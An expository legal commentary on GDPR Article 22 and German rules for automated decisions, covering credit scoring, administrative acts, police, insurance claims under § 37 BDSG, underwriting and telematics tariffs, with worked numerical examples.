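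Suppose a clerk costs the bank €45 an hour. Reviewing all 1,000 applications would then cost €15,000, or €25 for each of the 600 loans the bank grants. At 6 per cent, the woman would pay about €636 in interest over four years, so the bank can afford the review. A shop that sells €35 trousers on invoice cannot spend €15 checking each customer, but refusing invoice payment for trousers rarely affects anyone seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

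The bank could also let its software approve loans and have clerks review only the 300 applications it would refuse, which would take 100 hours a month. This makes it hard to argue that automatic refusals are necessary. This strict conclusion conflicts with the European Commission's guidance for businesses, which uses an online loan as its example of a necessary automated decision. The Commission's proposed rewording of Article 22 would resolve the conflict in the banks' favour.

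SCHUFA has a further problem, because the loan contract is between the woman and the bank. The English text of Article 22(2)(a) refers to a contract with "a data controller", which could be a different company from the one that takes the decision. The German text refers to *dem Verantwortlichen*, "the controller", which suggests it must be the same company. The CJEU stated in the SCHUFA judgment that SCHUFA would automatically breach the ban if § 31 BDSG, the scoring provision then in force, was incompatible with EU law. That is true only if neither the contract nor the consent exception applied, and the judges did not examine either.

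### Consent when the alternative is no loan

A person can waive the ban only by explicit consent, as Thomas Helbing points out. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. To be explicit, it must also be expressed in a clear statement, for example by ticking an empty box next to the sentence "Software alone may decide on my application". A clause in a bank's general terms is not enough.

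According to recital 42, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse without detriment. Article 7(4) also requires "utmost account" to be taken of whether a contract is conditional on consent to processing that the contract does not require. If automation is necessary for the loan, the bank can rely on the contract exception and does not need consent. If it is not necessary and no other exception applies, the bank needs consent, but Article 7(4) counts against that consent being free if the bank refuses to consider applicants who withhold it.

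Under the EDPB's guidelines on consent, the bank cannot argue that consent was free because the applicant could go to a competitor that still employs loan officers. Whether consent was free would then depend on what other companies offered. "Utmost account" is less than an absolute prohibition, so a court could still find that consent was freely given in an unusual case, but a bank would be unwise to rely on that possibility for 1,000 decisions a month.

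The bank can solve the problem by giving applicants a real choice on the form, such as an immediate decision by software or a decision by an employee within two working days, on the same terms. The bank may be able to charge for the second option. In the Meta case, the CJEU accepted that Meta could offer users who refuse consent an equivalent alternative "if necessary for an appropriate fee". If this carries over to loans, a fee of €15 for the clerk's time seems defensible, but raising the interest rate from 6 to 11 per cent would penalise applicants for refusing consent.

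Consent is even less suitable where one side has much more power. If forty people apply for a flat, few will risk annoying the landlord by asking for a human decision, and the same goes for job applicants. A person can withdraw consent at any time, though this does not make an earlier decision unlawful. Because consent has to be specific, consent to an automated decision by the bank does not cover one by SCHUFA unless the applicant was told about that decision and agreed to it too.

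### What a national law has to contain

The statutory exception in Article 22(2)(b) requires a law that applies to the controller, authorises the automated decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the people concerned, so a general provision is not enough. Helbing explains in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* that Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which allows processing for legitimate interests, is not such a law. Otherwise, any company with a good reason to automate would have an exception, and little of the ban would remain.

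The GDPR lists minimum safeguards only for the contract and consent exceptions, but the CJEU relied on recital 71 in its SCHUFA judgment to hold that a law that permits automated decisions must give people at least the same rights, including human intervention. The law must also oblige controllers to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct inaccurate data, minimise errors, keep the data secure and prevent discrimination.

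The law must also respect the principles in Article 5, such as accuracy and data minimisation, and the legal bases in Article 6. Member states may add detail to only two of these bases, legal obligations and public tasks. They may not add rules on consent, contracts or legitimate interests, the three bases that the CJEU considered likely to apply to SCHUFA.

When a company relies on legitimate interests, a court or authority must weigh them against the interests of the person concerned, and national law may not fix the result in advance. The CJEU weighed such interests itself in a second SCHUFA judgment on the same day, about people whose remaining debts a court had discharged after insolvency. It held that credit agencies may not keep the record of the discharge longer than the public insolvency register does, which in Germany was six months. SCHUFA had kept such records for three years.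 A German law under which the agencies' interest always prevails for three years would therefore be incompatible with the GDPR.

It is less clear how far a national law may restrict the data used in an automated decision. In April 2024, the Deutscher Anwaltverein commented on an early draft of § 37a BDSG, the new scoring provision. It argued that the opening clause covers rules on when a decision may be automated, but not separate permissions or bans for the data that go into a score. Yet it considered a ban on using addresses defensible as an additional safeguard. A law that exempts automated decisions only if the score ignores addresses sets a condition for the exemption, whereas a law that forbids agencies to process addresses regulates the processing itself. The first is easier to defend, though both would probably lead SCHUFA to use the same data.

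### An exception is not a legal basis

To let software decide without a person, a controller needs both an exception under Article 22(2) and a legal basis under Article 6 for using the data. Suppose the woman has explicitly agreed to an automated decision, but the bank also feeds its software her shopping history, which it bought from a data broker. Her consent lifts the ban on automation, but it does not entitle the bank to use the shopping history. Conversely, the bank may have a legitimate interest in checking her credit record but no exception that lets the software decide.

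The two articles are easy to confuse because they use similar terms:

| | Article 6: may the controller use the data? | Article 22(2): may software alone decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | If the processing is necessary | If the automated decision is necessary |
| Consent | If it is valid | If it is valid and explicit |
| Law | For legal obligations and public tasks | If the law authorises the decision and contains safeguards |
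| Legitimate interests | Unless the person's interests prevail | No such exception |

For the refused loan, the full test has seven steps:

1. Identify the controllers. If the bank draws strongly on SCHUFA's score, SCHUFA has to go through the test as well as the bank.
2. Check whether there is an Article 22 decision. If not, the ban does not apply, but the next two steps still do.
3. Find a legal basis in Article 6 for each use of the data. For the details on the application form, the bank can rely on Article 6(1)(b), because the woman asked it to consider her for a loan.
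4. Check compliance with Article 5. A debt that she has paid off must not still count as unpaid.
5. Find an exception in Article 22(2). For a €5,000 loan, explicit consent is the safest choice if the bank also offers a decision by an employee.
6. Check whether the decision uses special-category data. If so, it also has to comply with Article 22(4).
7. Provide the safeguards and tell the applicant that software will decide.

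The bank has to pass every step and be able to prove that it complies. TU Berlin's *Prüfschema für automatisierte Entscheidungsfindungen nach Artikel 22 DSGVO* (2025), a checklist for automated decisions, therefore asks users to tick "yes", "no" or "needs clarification" and to give reasons for their answers.

### Special-category data

Article 9 allows the use of special-category data on ten grounds, including medical treatment and obligations under employment law. Article 22(4) accepts only two of them for automated decisions: explicit consent and a law serving a substantial public interest. A hospital may use a patient's diagnosis to treat her without her explicit consent, but the medical-treatment ground does not allow it to let software alone refuse her an operation.

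The consent must cover the use of the sensitive data, so agreeing to an automated decision in general is not enough. If the controller relies on a law instead, that law must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain specific protective measures. Saving an authority money would hardly count as a substantial public interest. Either way, the controller also needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) and suitable safeguards.

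Controllers can easily overlook such data. The CJEU held on 4 October 2024, in a judgment that Helbing also summarises, that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data. A German payslip shows whether the employee pays church tax, which reveals their religion. If the bank's software reads only the net income, its decision is not based on religion. But if a self-learning model evaluates the whole payslip, the bank may be unable to rule out a decision based on religion, so it would be safer to remove the church tax entry first.

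Article 22 does not mention children, but recital 71 states that automated decisions "should not concern a child". A recital cannot create a ban by itself. The Deutscher Anwaltverein nevertheless thought § 37a had to exclude minors from scoring to meet the conditions of the opening clause.

### Automated administrative acts

Public authorities rarely have a contract with the people they decide about, and according to recital 43, consent given to an authority is unlikely to be free. They therefore depend mainly on statutes to permit automated decisions. National parliaments also have more freedom here than in private credit scoring, because they may add detail to the legal bases for legal obligations and public tasks.

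Ludwigs and Velling note that § 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, VwVfG) has provided since 1 January 2017 for administrative acts, which are an authority's binding decisions in individual cases, to be issued entirely by machine. Under the wording in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, a legal provision must permit the automation, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion if it can choose between several lawful outcomes, such as whether to order the demolition of an illegally built shed. It has a margin of assessment if courts review its judgement only to a limited extent, as when it marks a state examination.

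Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, for example, allows the regional broadcasters to issue broadcasting fee notices automatically, again only if there is no discretion or margin of assessment, that is, if an official deciding by hand would have nothing to weigh up.

§ 155(4) of the Fiscal Code (Abgabenordnung) and § 31a of Social Code Book X do not need a further permission. The tax provision, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages quote in full, also lets software correct, revoke or amend assessments. It treats the tax office's decision as made when the automated processing finishes. The social-security provision requires the authority to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automated procedure would miss. For example, if someone explains that last month's high income was a one-off bonus, the authority must take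 this into account.

Whether these provisions contain enough safeguards to satisfy the CJEU is debatable, because none of the three sections expressly gives people all the rights listed in the SCHUFA judgment. But a taxpayer can ask in the tax return for an official to handle the case, and can also object to the assessment free of charge, which obliges the tax office to examine the case again. The better view is that safeguards may be spread across the general rules of procedure, since people are no worse protected if the right to object is in another section.

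Bavaria has gone further than § 35a. According to the weekly Bayerische Staatszeitung, its parliament passed an act that also allows artificial intelligence to make discretionary decisions. The state government wants to start with subsidies, public contracts, permits for markets and simple building permits. It argues that decisions made with AI draw on broader knowledge and that officials make mistakes too. The Greens called the act a "blank cheque" without limits or transparency, and the Social Democrats predicted a flood of lawsuits.

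Using AI for discretionary decisions does not in itself breach Article 22, because the restriction to cases without discretion comes from German law. The safeguards are more important, and although people can still go to court, a judge's review does not replace human intervention by the authority. If neither the act nor the general rules of procedure provide for such intervention, the exception in Article 22(2)(b) does not apply.

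A federal bill to reduce bureaucracy leaves § 35a unchanged, even in the version that the interior committee recommended in May 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses (4. Ausschuss)*, 2026). Austria is changing its general law. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that the lower house voted on 23 September for fully automated decisions and for benefits that people receive without applying, modelled on the country's family allowance. Such benefits are less likely to harm recipients, but people left out by the software may never learn that there was anything to contest.

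### Police and prosecutors

For the police and prosecutors, § 54 BDSG applies instead of Article 22. In the English version, activeMind.legal's *§ 54 Automated individual decision*, the only exception is authorisation by law, so neither a contract nor consent is enough. This makes sense because a suspect questioned by the police can hardly refuse consent freely. The customs authority, for example, would need a law that permits software to impose a fine for smuggling without an official's involvement.

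In other respects § 54 is less strict. It covers legal effects only if they are adverse. It allows decisions based on special-category data if suitable protective measures are in place, whereas Article 22(4) would also require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

§ 54 does not mention a human reviewer either, although the EU directive it implements requires the authorising law to provide at least a right to human intervention. Berlin's data-protection act includes this right in its version of the rule, according to a translation by the consultancy DATUREX. The Berlin version is better drafted because legislators are reminded of the requirement whenever they authorise a new kind of automated decision. Under § 54, a parliament could overlook it, and the person affected might have to rely on the directive in court.

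## The German rule for insurance claims

§ 37 BDSG allows insurers to let software alone decide certain claims. The software may, for example, pay a €620 claim for a cracked windscreen in full or reduce a dentist's bill to the rate the dentists' fee schedule allows. Such decisions matter to the industry because there are so many of them. In 2023, the *Stellungnahme des Gesamtverbandes der Deutschen Versicherungswirtschaft zum Referentenentwurf*, a statement by the German insurers' association (GDV), reported that the association's members had more than 465 million contracts and made over €180 billion in payments a year.

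The wording of § 37 dates from 2017. The act of 12 May 2026 deleted § 31 and added § 37a but did not change § 37 (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge*, 2026).

### What § 37 requires

Paragraph 1 leaves the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent in place and adds another. Insurers may take an Article 22 decision if they take it "in the context of providing services pursuant to an insurance contract" and one of two further conditions applies:

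- No. 1: the insurer has granted the data subject's request.
- No. 2: the decision rests on the application of binding fee rules for medical treatment, and the insurer provides safeguards in case it does not grant the application in full.

The safeguards in no. 2 include at least the rights to obtain human intervention by the insurer, to state one's view and to contest the decision. In DATUREX's translation, the insurer must inform people of these rights "no later than at the time of the notification" that it has not fully granted their application. Paragraph 2 allows the insurer to base both kinds of decision on health data if it takes specific protective measures.

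"Providing services" is a slightly misleading translation of *Leistungserbringung*, which here means paying what the insurer owes after an insured event such as an accident or illness. It does not include deciding whether to insure someone or at what premium.

§ 37 also requires an insurance contract. Members of Germany's statutory health insurance funds don't have one, because their cover follows from social law, so § 31a of Social Code Book X applies to the funds' automated decisions instead. Many civil servants send the same doctor's bill to a private insurer and to a state office that pays them a health allowance. § 37 applies only to the insurer, even if both use software to check the bill.

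### Claimants who are not customers

The insurance contract can be with someone other than the claimant. If a driver damages someone else's car, German law gives the victim a direct claim against the driver's liability insurer. The insurer owes her money because of its contract with the driver, so it is providing services pursuant to an insurance contract when it pays her.

The GDPR's contract exception does not help the insurer here because it requires a contract with the data subject. The insurer could ask the victim for explicit consent, but GDV objected in its 2017 *Stellungnahme des Gesamtverbandes der Deutschen Versicherungswirtschaft zum Regierungsentwurf* that this would usually take an extra round of communication and delay the payment. § 37 allows the automated decision without consent if the insurer grants the victim's claim.

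Relatives insured under someone else's policy, such as a daughter covered by her father's health insurance, are in a similar position. According to GDV, the government's reasons for its 2017 bill assumed that Article 22 does not apply to the claims of such co-insured people at all. GDV found this plausible but wanted the statute to say so. The assumption has looked less safe since the SCHUFA judgment. A refusal to pay for the daughter's treatment can affect her significantly even if the insurer addresses the letter to her father. The wording of § 37 covers her in any case, because the insurer decides under an insurance contract.

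The driver who caused the accident is also a data subject, and he may deny that it was his fault. If software pays the victim, it grants a request from her, not from him, and he may lose his no-claims discount. No. 1 should therefore lift the ban only for the victim. If the payment affects the driver seriously enough for Article 22 to apply, the insurer needs another exception for him.

### When has the insurer granted the request?

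No. 1 does not contain the word "fully", whereas no. 2 expressly mentions applications that the insurer does not grant in full. No. 1 could therefore be read to mean that paying €900 on a €1,000 claim is enough. But this would be strange, because no. 1 contains no safeguards. A motor insurer could cut any claim without offering a human reviewer, while a health insurer would have to offer one after cutting a doctor's bill by €10.

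The insurers do not read no. 1 so generously either. In GDV's example, a customer with accident insurance claims a daily allowance for 11 days in hospital but submits a certificate for 10. Software reads the certificate and immediately pays for 10 days. GDV accepts that § 37 does not allow this, even though the customer may have miscounted.

A claimant's request is not always clear. Suppose a customer with comprehensive motor insurance and an excess of €300 submits a repair bill for €1,400 and receives €1,100. He has received everything he requested if he asked the insurer to settle the damage under his policy, but not if he entered €1,400 in a box for the amount on the form. A sensible test is whether a reasonable claimant would regard the payment as complete, as most people who know about their excess would.

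Insurers can also influence the request through the design of their apps. For example, an app might assess a photo of a dented door, offer €640 and ask the car's owner to tap "accept". If her tap counts as the request, the insurer will always grant it. But the software assessed the damage before she asked for a particular sum, and she may have accepted only because she did not know the repair would cost €900. No. 1 should not apply here, because she was responding to the software's decision.

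### Which fee rules are binding?

German doctors charge private patients according to the *Gebührenordnung für Ärzte* (GOÄ), a federal regulation, and dentists have their own schedule. Both are binding fee rules. Alternative practitioners often use a published list of customary fees that is not binding, so an insurer whose software reduces their bills to the listed amounts cannot rely on no. 2.

The limits in an insurer's own tariff are also binding, but only as contract terms. A clause that caps payments for glasses at €300 does not regulate what an optician may charge, so it is hardly a fee rule for medical treatment.

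No. 2 also applies to insurers other than health insurers. If an accident victim sends her doctor's bill to a motor insurer, the insurer's software may check it against the GOÄ under the same conditions.

The duty to inform people of their rights makes the safeguards more useful, since a patient who thinks an employee cut the bill has little reason to ask for a human review. Read literally, "no later than" would allow the insurer to give this information years earlier, in the policy documents. However, a patient whose bill is cut eight years after signing is unlikely to remember the passage, so the insurer should repeat it in the letter about the cut.

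### From the 2016 draft to the present text

§ 6a of the old BDSG exempted automated decisions that granted a request. According to GDV, it also let insurers use software to refuse claims in whole or in part, even if they had no contract with the claimant, as long as the insurers protected the claimant's interests.

The Interior Ministry originally wanted to keep much of this. Its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung des Datenschutzrechts an die Verordnung (EU) 2016/679* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2016) was in its second round of coordination between the ministries on 11 November 2016, and the ministry sent a draft out for comment on 23 November (Digitale Gesellschaft, 2016). GDV reports that § 35 of the ministry's draft covered decisions in "another legal relationship" and also allowed partial refusals.

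The government then narrowed the rule in the bill printed as Bundestag paper 18/11325 in February 2017. The provision, now § 37, applied only to insurance and allowed refusals only if they were based on medical fee rules.

| Automated decision | Old § 6a | Ministry draft, 2016 | § 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident victim's claim paid in full | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Accident victim's claim paid in part | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards | Not allowed |
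| Doctor's bill cut under the fee schedule | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards |

GDV did not understand why the government had dropped most partial refusals, and asked it to return to the ministry's version. The consumer federation vzbv argued instead that § 37 went too far, exceeding the room that the GDPR leaves to national law. Parliament did not change the provision in response to either objection.

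The ministry proposed deleting no. 1 in August 2023. The government adopted the proposal in its *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2024), which would also have given § 37 a new heading referring only to medical treatment. The government argued that Article 22 does not cover a decision that grants a request in full. It also worried that no. 1 could lead readers to conclude that the ban covers harmless decisions as well.

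GDV considered the ministry's reading of Article 22 very defensible but wanted to keep no. 1 until the CJEU had ruled on the question. The bill lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended in 2025. The act of May 2026 adopted most of the bill's scoring provision but not its changes to § 37, so no. 1 is still in force. The omission may not reflect a view on no. 1, because the act was mainly about consumer credit and parliament may have had no reason to deal with insurance claims.

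### A doctor's bill cut from 3.5 to 2.3 times the scheduled rate

The GOÄ assigns every medical service a number of points, each worth 5.82873 cents. The doctor multiplies the resulting amount by a factor that, for most personal services, lies between 1 and 3.5 and depends on the difficulty of the service, the time it took and the circumstances. A factor above 2.3 is allowed only if something unusual about the case justifies it, and the doctor must explain this in writing.

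Suppose a doctor examines a patient's abdominal organs, which is item 7 in the schedule and worth 160 points. The basic rate is 160 × 5.82873 cents, or about €9.33. The doctor charges 3.5 times this rate, and the private health insurer's software reduces the factor to 2.3. The table also shows two more expensive services:

| Service | Points | At 3.5 times | At 2.3 times | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
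| Examination (item 7) | 160 | €32.64 | €21.45 | €11.19 |
| Discussion of a life-changing diagnosis (item 34) | 300 | €61.20 | €40.22 | €20.98 |
| An operation worth 2,000 points | 2,000 | €408.01 | €268.12 | €139.89 |

The cut is always about 34 per cent of the bill. If the higher factor was justified, the patient still owes the doctor the full amount, so he has to pay the difference himself.

No. 1 does not apply, because the insurer has not granted the whole request. Whether no. 2 applies depends on why the software reduced the factor.

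The case is simple if the bill contains no explanation for the factor of 3.5, because the GOÄ requires one and software can detect that it is missing. It is also simple if the doctor charges for a brief examination of the patient's symptoms (item 5) alongside item 7, because the schedule rules out that combination. In both cases the insurer is applying a binding fee rule.

The case is harder if the doctor has written that scars from an earlier operation made the examination unusually long. The software then has to judge whether this justifies the higher factor. The insurer can argue that judging difficulty and time is still applying the fee schedule, because both criteria are part of the GOÄ. It can also point out that § 37, unlike § 35a VwVfG for public authorities, does not exclude decisions involving discretion or a margin of assessment.

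The wording supports the insurer. Still, an insurer would be wise to have an employee read any explanation that refers to the particular patient. Software that rejects every explanation, or accepts only certain phrases, is not really applying the GOÄ criteria, so the insurer could not rely on no. 2.

Whatever the reason for the cut, the letter to the patient should state that he can give his view, contest the result and ask for an employee to review it. He might send a longer explanation from the doctor. The bill shows what the doctor diagnosed or treated, so the insurer also needs to rely on paragraph 2.

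An insurer might argue that losing €11.19 is too slight an effect for Article 22 to apply, and that its letter does not change what it owes, since the patient can still sue for the rest. These arguments are reasonable for a single examination but less convincing for the operation, where the patient is €139.89 short. Because the same software checks both bills, it is simpler for the insurer to provide the safeguards every time.

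#### Refusing treatment as unnecessary

Private health insurers have to pay only for medically necessary treatment. German courts consider treatment necessary if the objective findings at the time made it medically justifiable to regard it as necessary. An insurer's software might compare a patient's diagnosis with thousands of earlier cases and reject a €1,900 claim for a course of therapy because patients like her usually recover without it.

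The insurer's one argument for relying on no. 2 here could be that the refusal applies the GOÄ. § 1(2) GOÄ allows doctors to charge only for services required for medically necessary care, unless the patient asked for more.

This goes too far, because No. 2 refers to rules on fees, and a rule on whether someone needed treatment does not set a fee. If it counted as one, insurers could use software to refuse payment for any treatment by a doctor, and the restriction to fee rules would have almost no effect. The patient can also lose more from a finding that the therapy was unnecessary than from a cut in the factor. She would have to pay the whole bill instead of about a third of it, and she may stop the treatment as a result.

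The insurer can rarely rely on the GDPR's other exceptions. According to GDV, the German data-protection authorities do not regard fully automated decisions as necessary for an insurance contract, because insurers can also carry out the contract manually. The authorities accept consent only if the insurer offers a free choice of a human decision from the start. In practice, the software can mark the claim as doubtful, but someone with medical knowledge should decide it.

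### An accident victim's rental car

The following case expands an example from GDV's 2017 statement. A driver damages a woman's parked car. The repair takes two days and costs €2,400. She rents another car for seven days at €55 a day and claims €2,785 in total from the driver's liability insurer. The insurer's software pays for the repair and two rental days, which comes to €2,510, and refuses the remaining €275.

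GDV wanted the law to allow this decision because the victim gets most of her money quickly and can ask for a manual check if she disagrees. But the decision meets neither condition in § 37, because the insurer has not granted the request in full and the price of a rental car is not a medical fee. The contract exception does not apply either, because the victim has no contract with the insurer.

There are good reasons for a person to review the five refused days. A victim can recover the cost of a rental car for as long as she reasonably needed one, which may be longer than the garage spent working on her car. She may have had to wait for an expert to inspect the damage or for a spare part to arrive. Software that only compares repair time with rental time would miss these delays.

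The insurer can still automate part of the decision. Its software could pay the €2,510 at once and refer the five remaining rental days to an employee, who decides on them without waiting for a complaint. The automated part then grants everything it covers. This division does not seem artificial, because the repair and each rental day are separate costs.

GDV described a slightly different procedure for a doctor's bill that included an examination for a cold unrelated to the accident. The software would leave out this item, and the victim would have to contact the insurer if she wanted the money. Leaving an item out until the victim protests amounts to refusing it. If the insurer instead writes that an employee will decide about the item, and an employee then does so, the software has not refused anything.

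As with the doctor's bill, the insurer could argue that €275 is too little to affect the victim significantly. That may be true for many car owners, but the rule also has to work for larger claims. If the same software refuses to cover three weeks' rental for a self-employed courier, the refused sum is €1,155, which the courier may need in order to pay the rental company.

A customer with comprehensive insurance would be in a different position, at least in theory, because he has a contract with the insurer. GDV assumed in 2017 that the contract exception allowed software to cut his claim. But in 2023 it reported that the authorities read "necessary" narrowly, so insurers cannot safely rely on the exception.

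### Is the exception for granted requests superfluous?

No. 1 is useful only if Article 22 covers favourable decisions. GDV lists Buchner and Herbst, who think the ban does not cover decisions that grant a request, and Helfrich, Martini and Weichert, who think it does. By 2023, the German data-protection authorities had not taken the industry's side.

If Buchner and Herbst are right, no. 1 allows something that Article 22 never prohibited, which does little harm apart from inviting the misleading inference that worried the government. If the others are right, as the wording of Article 22 suggests, insurers do need no. 1, but its validity becomes doubtful, because under the SCHUFA judgment a national exception must provide at least the three rights listed in no. 2, and no. 1 provides none of them.

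One defence of no. 1 is that which safeguards are suitable depends on the risk. Someone who has received the full €620 for her windscreen has nothing to contest, and requiring the insurer to grant the whole request protects her better than a right to complain would. This argument is convincing for ordinary claims, but less so if the payment comes with a condition, for instance that the victim give up all further claims from an accident whose consequences she does not yet know.

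However, the CJEU wrote "at least" in a case about scores that mostly harm people, not payments they had asked for. For insurance claims, it could take the list of safeguards literally or accept that a fully granted request needs less protection. Insurers can largely avoid the risk of a literal reading by offering the three rights to every claimant. This would cost them little, since hardly anyone who has received the full amount will ask for a review.

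### Are the safeguards for fee decisions sufficient?

No. 2 is easier to defend because it contains the three rights that the CJEU requires. It also improves on Article 22(3), which lists the rights but sets no deadline for telling people about them, by requiring the insurer to inform the patient by the time he learns that his claim has been cut.

vzbv's objection that § 37 stretches the opening clause is therefore hard to maintain against no. 2 as a whole. Article 22(2)(b) does not limit the subjects on which member states may legislate. What matters is whether the safeguards are good enough.

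§ 37 does not list the other duties that the CJEU expects in such a law, such as using sound statistical methods and preventing discrimination. For health data, paragraph 2 refers to § 22(2) BDSG, which names measures such as logging, restricted access, encryption and regular checks that the protection works. These measures address security and, to some extent, errors, but not statistical methods or discrimination.

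This gap hardly matters as long as the software only multiplies points by a factor and looks for forbidden combinations. Such software makes no predictions whose statistical quality could be tested, and it does the same calculation for every patient. The gap is more serious if a self-learning model decides whether a doctor's explanation is good enough. Such a model might reject explanations more often from doctors who write poor German, and their patients would bear the cost. No. 2 requires "appropriate measures" in general, which a court could interpret to include tests for such effects. That would probably save the provision, but a clear duty in the statute would be better.

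### Health data and the public interest

§ 37(2) does not depend on consent, so under Article 22(4) it has to be proportionate and serve a substantial public interest.

The public interest is clearest in private health insurance. According to Boetius, Rogler and Schäfer in *Rechtshandbuch Private Krankenversicherung*, it provides full cover for about 10 per cent of the German population, and privately insured people are in contact with their health insurer three to four times a year on average. In a country of about 83 million, that would mean some 25 to 33 million contacts a year from those with full cover alone. Private insurance replaces the statutory system for them, so the public has an interest in insurers paying bills quickly and cover remaining affordable.

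On the other hand, the insurers could pay employees to check the bills, as they did before they had the software. In 2017, GDV defended paragraph 2 mainly by arguing that it would bring faster payments, objective decisions and considerable savings from not checking claims by hand. Lower costs for a private company are not in themselves a substantial public interest. They become relevant only if they keep premiums down for people who depend on the insurance, and § 37 neither requires this nor names any public interest.

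For bills that the software checks against the GOÄ, the arguments in favour seem slightly stronger. The software uses the health data for a narrow purpose, the patient has the right to a human reviewer, and the insurance is essential to those who have it.

But paragraph 2 applies to every kind of insurance. GDV welcomed this and gave the example of a motor insurer whose software reads an accident victim's medical bill and a description of her injury, then pays. It is much harder to find a substantial public interest in automatically settling small injury claims, or a travel insurance claim for a holiday cancelled because of flu. The best argument for the provision is that it does little harm to these claimants either, because no. 1 requires the insurer to pay everything they asked for. That helps to show that the provision is proportionate, but not that it serves a substantial public interest.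 A court might therefore uphold paragraph 2 for health insurance and refuse to apply it to other kinds of insurance.

Paragraph 2 allows a decision to be based on health data, but even if it is valid, it is uncertain whether it also gives the insurer a legal basis for using the data. Insurers do not seem to rely on it for this, since GDV asked in 2023 for a clear statutory permission to process health data for insurance contracts. GDV thinks Article 9(2)(f) of the GDPR, which permits processing for legal claims, already covers claims handling, but most German authorities disagree.

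Many insurers therefore ask for explicit consent to process health data. If that consent is freely given and also covers the automated decision, it satisfies Article 22(4), and the insurer need not rely on the public interest behind paragraph 2. But consent is uncertain too. By 2023, the industry had been negotiating a model declaration with the DSK for more than four years, and GDV complained that individual authorities had begun to challenge such consent as involuntary.

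## Automated underwriting and premiums, which the insurance rule does not cover

In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to insure somebody and on what terms. The insurer assesses the risk that the applicant will make a claim, then accepts the application, refuses it, charges a higher premium or excludes something from the cover, such as back problems. § 37 BDSG does not allow software to take these decisions, because it applies only to services under an insurance contract, which the applicant does not have yet.

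The insurers' association, GDV, agrees with this reading. In its *Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes*, dated 28 February 2024, it asked for § 37 to cover the conclusion of contracts and referred to examples in its earlier statement on the ministry's draft of August 2023. In one example, a customer wants accident insurance before a sports holiday that weekend, and the insurer offers an online application with one health question. GDV accepts that § 37 does not expressly allow software to decide on the application.

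The gap affects acceptances as well as refusals. GDV's *Stellungnahme zur Evaluierung der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)* says it is unsettled whether accepting an application falls under Article 22. If it does, as the wording suggests, software may pay a claim in full under § 37 but cannot lawfully accept an application, even on exactly the terms the customer asked for.

Insurers must therefore either show that automation is necessary for the contract or obtain explicit consent. The new scoring provision, § 37a, rarely helps them because it excludes scores that use age, address or health data, and insurers commonly use all three to price risks.

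### Motor insurance priced from a form

An online form for motor insurance might ask for the model of car, the yearly mileage, the driver's age, the postcode and the number of years without a claim. The software multiplies a basic premium by a factor for each answer. If the basic premium is €600 a year, the factor for a 22-year-old driver is 1.5, the factor for her postcode is 1.1 and the others are 1, she pays €990 a year.

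Insurers regularly check applicants' credit too. Hänold (2017), in *Profiling und automatisierte Einzelentscheidungen im Versicherungsbereich*, reports that in motor insurance the result automatically determines some decisions, including whether to accept the applicant, what to exclude and how much to charge. Car owners with a SCHUFA entry have accidents more often, and people with poor credit tend to drive older cars, which also affects the risk. If the credit check multiplies a €990 premium by 1.2, the driver pays €1,188.

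Refusal is less of a risk in car liability insurance than in other kinds of insurance. Car owners must have liability cover, and German law obliges insurers to provide it, with few exceptions, so a poor credit score alone does not normally justify a refusal. Insurers may, however, refuse comprehensive cover.

The extra €198 is part of the price of a new contract, so it falls under Article 22 only if its effect on the driver is similarly significant to a legal effect. That seems unlikely if she can get a dozen other quotes in ten minutes. She has a better case if every insurer relies on the same SCHUFA entry and she cannot get to work without a car.

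If Article 22 applies, the insurer will probably argue that automation is necessary. The German authorities' objection that an employee could do the same work is less convincing for a fixed tariff than for a loan. An employee who entered the same answers into the same tariff would also arrive at €990, unless the insurer let employees depart from the tariff. But an employee could improve the credit check by finding out that the driver has paid off the debt behind the SCHUFA entry. An insurer could therefore defend automating the tariff and still need either a person to decide on the surcharge or the driver's freely given consent to automating it.

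### A tariff that follows the driver

With a telematics tariff, an app or a device in the car records how the customer drives, and the insurer turns the recordings into a score. According to Hänold, Sparkassen Direktversicherung introduced the first German tariff of this kind in 2014. The tariffs she describes are aimed mainly at young drivers, base the score chiefly on braking and acceleration, and offer a discount for a good score.

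Suppose the premium is €900, and customers get a 20 per cent discount for a score of 80 or more and 10 per cent for a score from 70 to 79. A customer with a score of 80 pays €720 and one with 79 pays €810, so one point costs €90. Hänold regards the discount as an automated individual decision because it depends on the score alone. It also has a legal effect, since the customer already has a contract and the score changes what he owes.

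The case for contractual necessity is stronger for this product than for any other in this section. The customer has chosen a contract whose price depends on his driving, and no employee could watch him drive 12,000 kilometres. An employee could check the score before the insurer calculates the discount, but would see only the recordings it was based on.

Consent is also a valid basis, as long as the customer could have chosen an ordinary tariff. Hänold cites the view that customers can get one without a considerable surcharge, and notes that even with the largest discount, a telematics tariff is not always the cheapest on the market. Consent would be harder to regard as freely given if ordinary cover cost, say, twice as much.

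The safeguards matter because the recordings lack context. A customer who brakes hard when a child runs into the road may lose the point that costs him €90. Under Article 22(3) he can explain this to an employee, who must be able to correct the score. A record of when and where he braked will help, if the insurer has kept one, but storing every journey creates a privacy problem.

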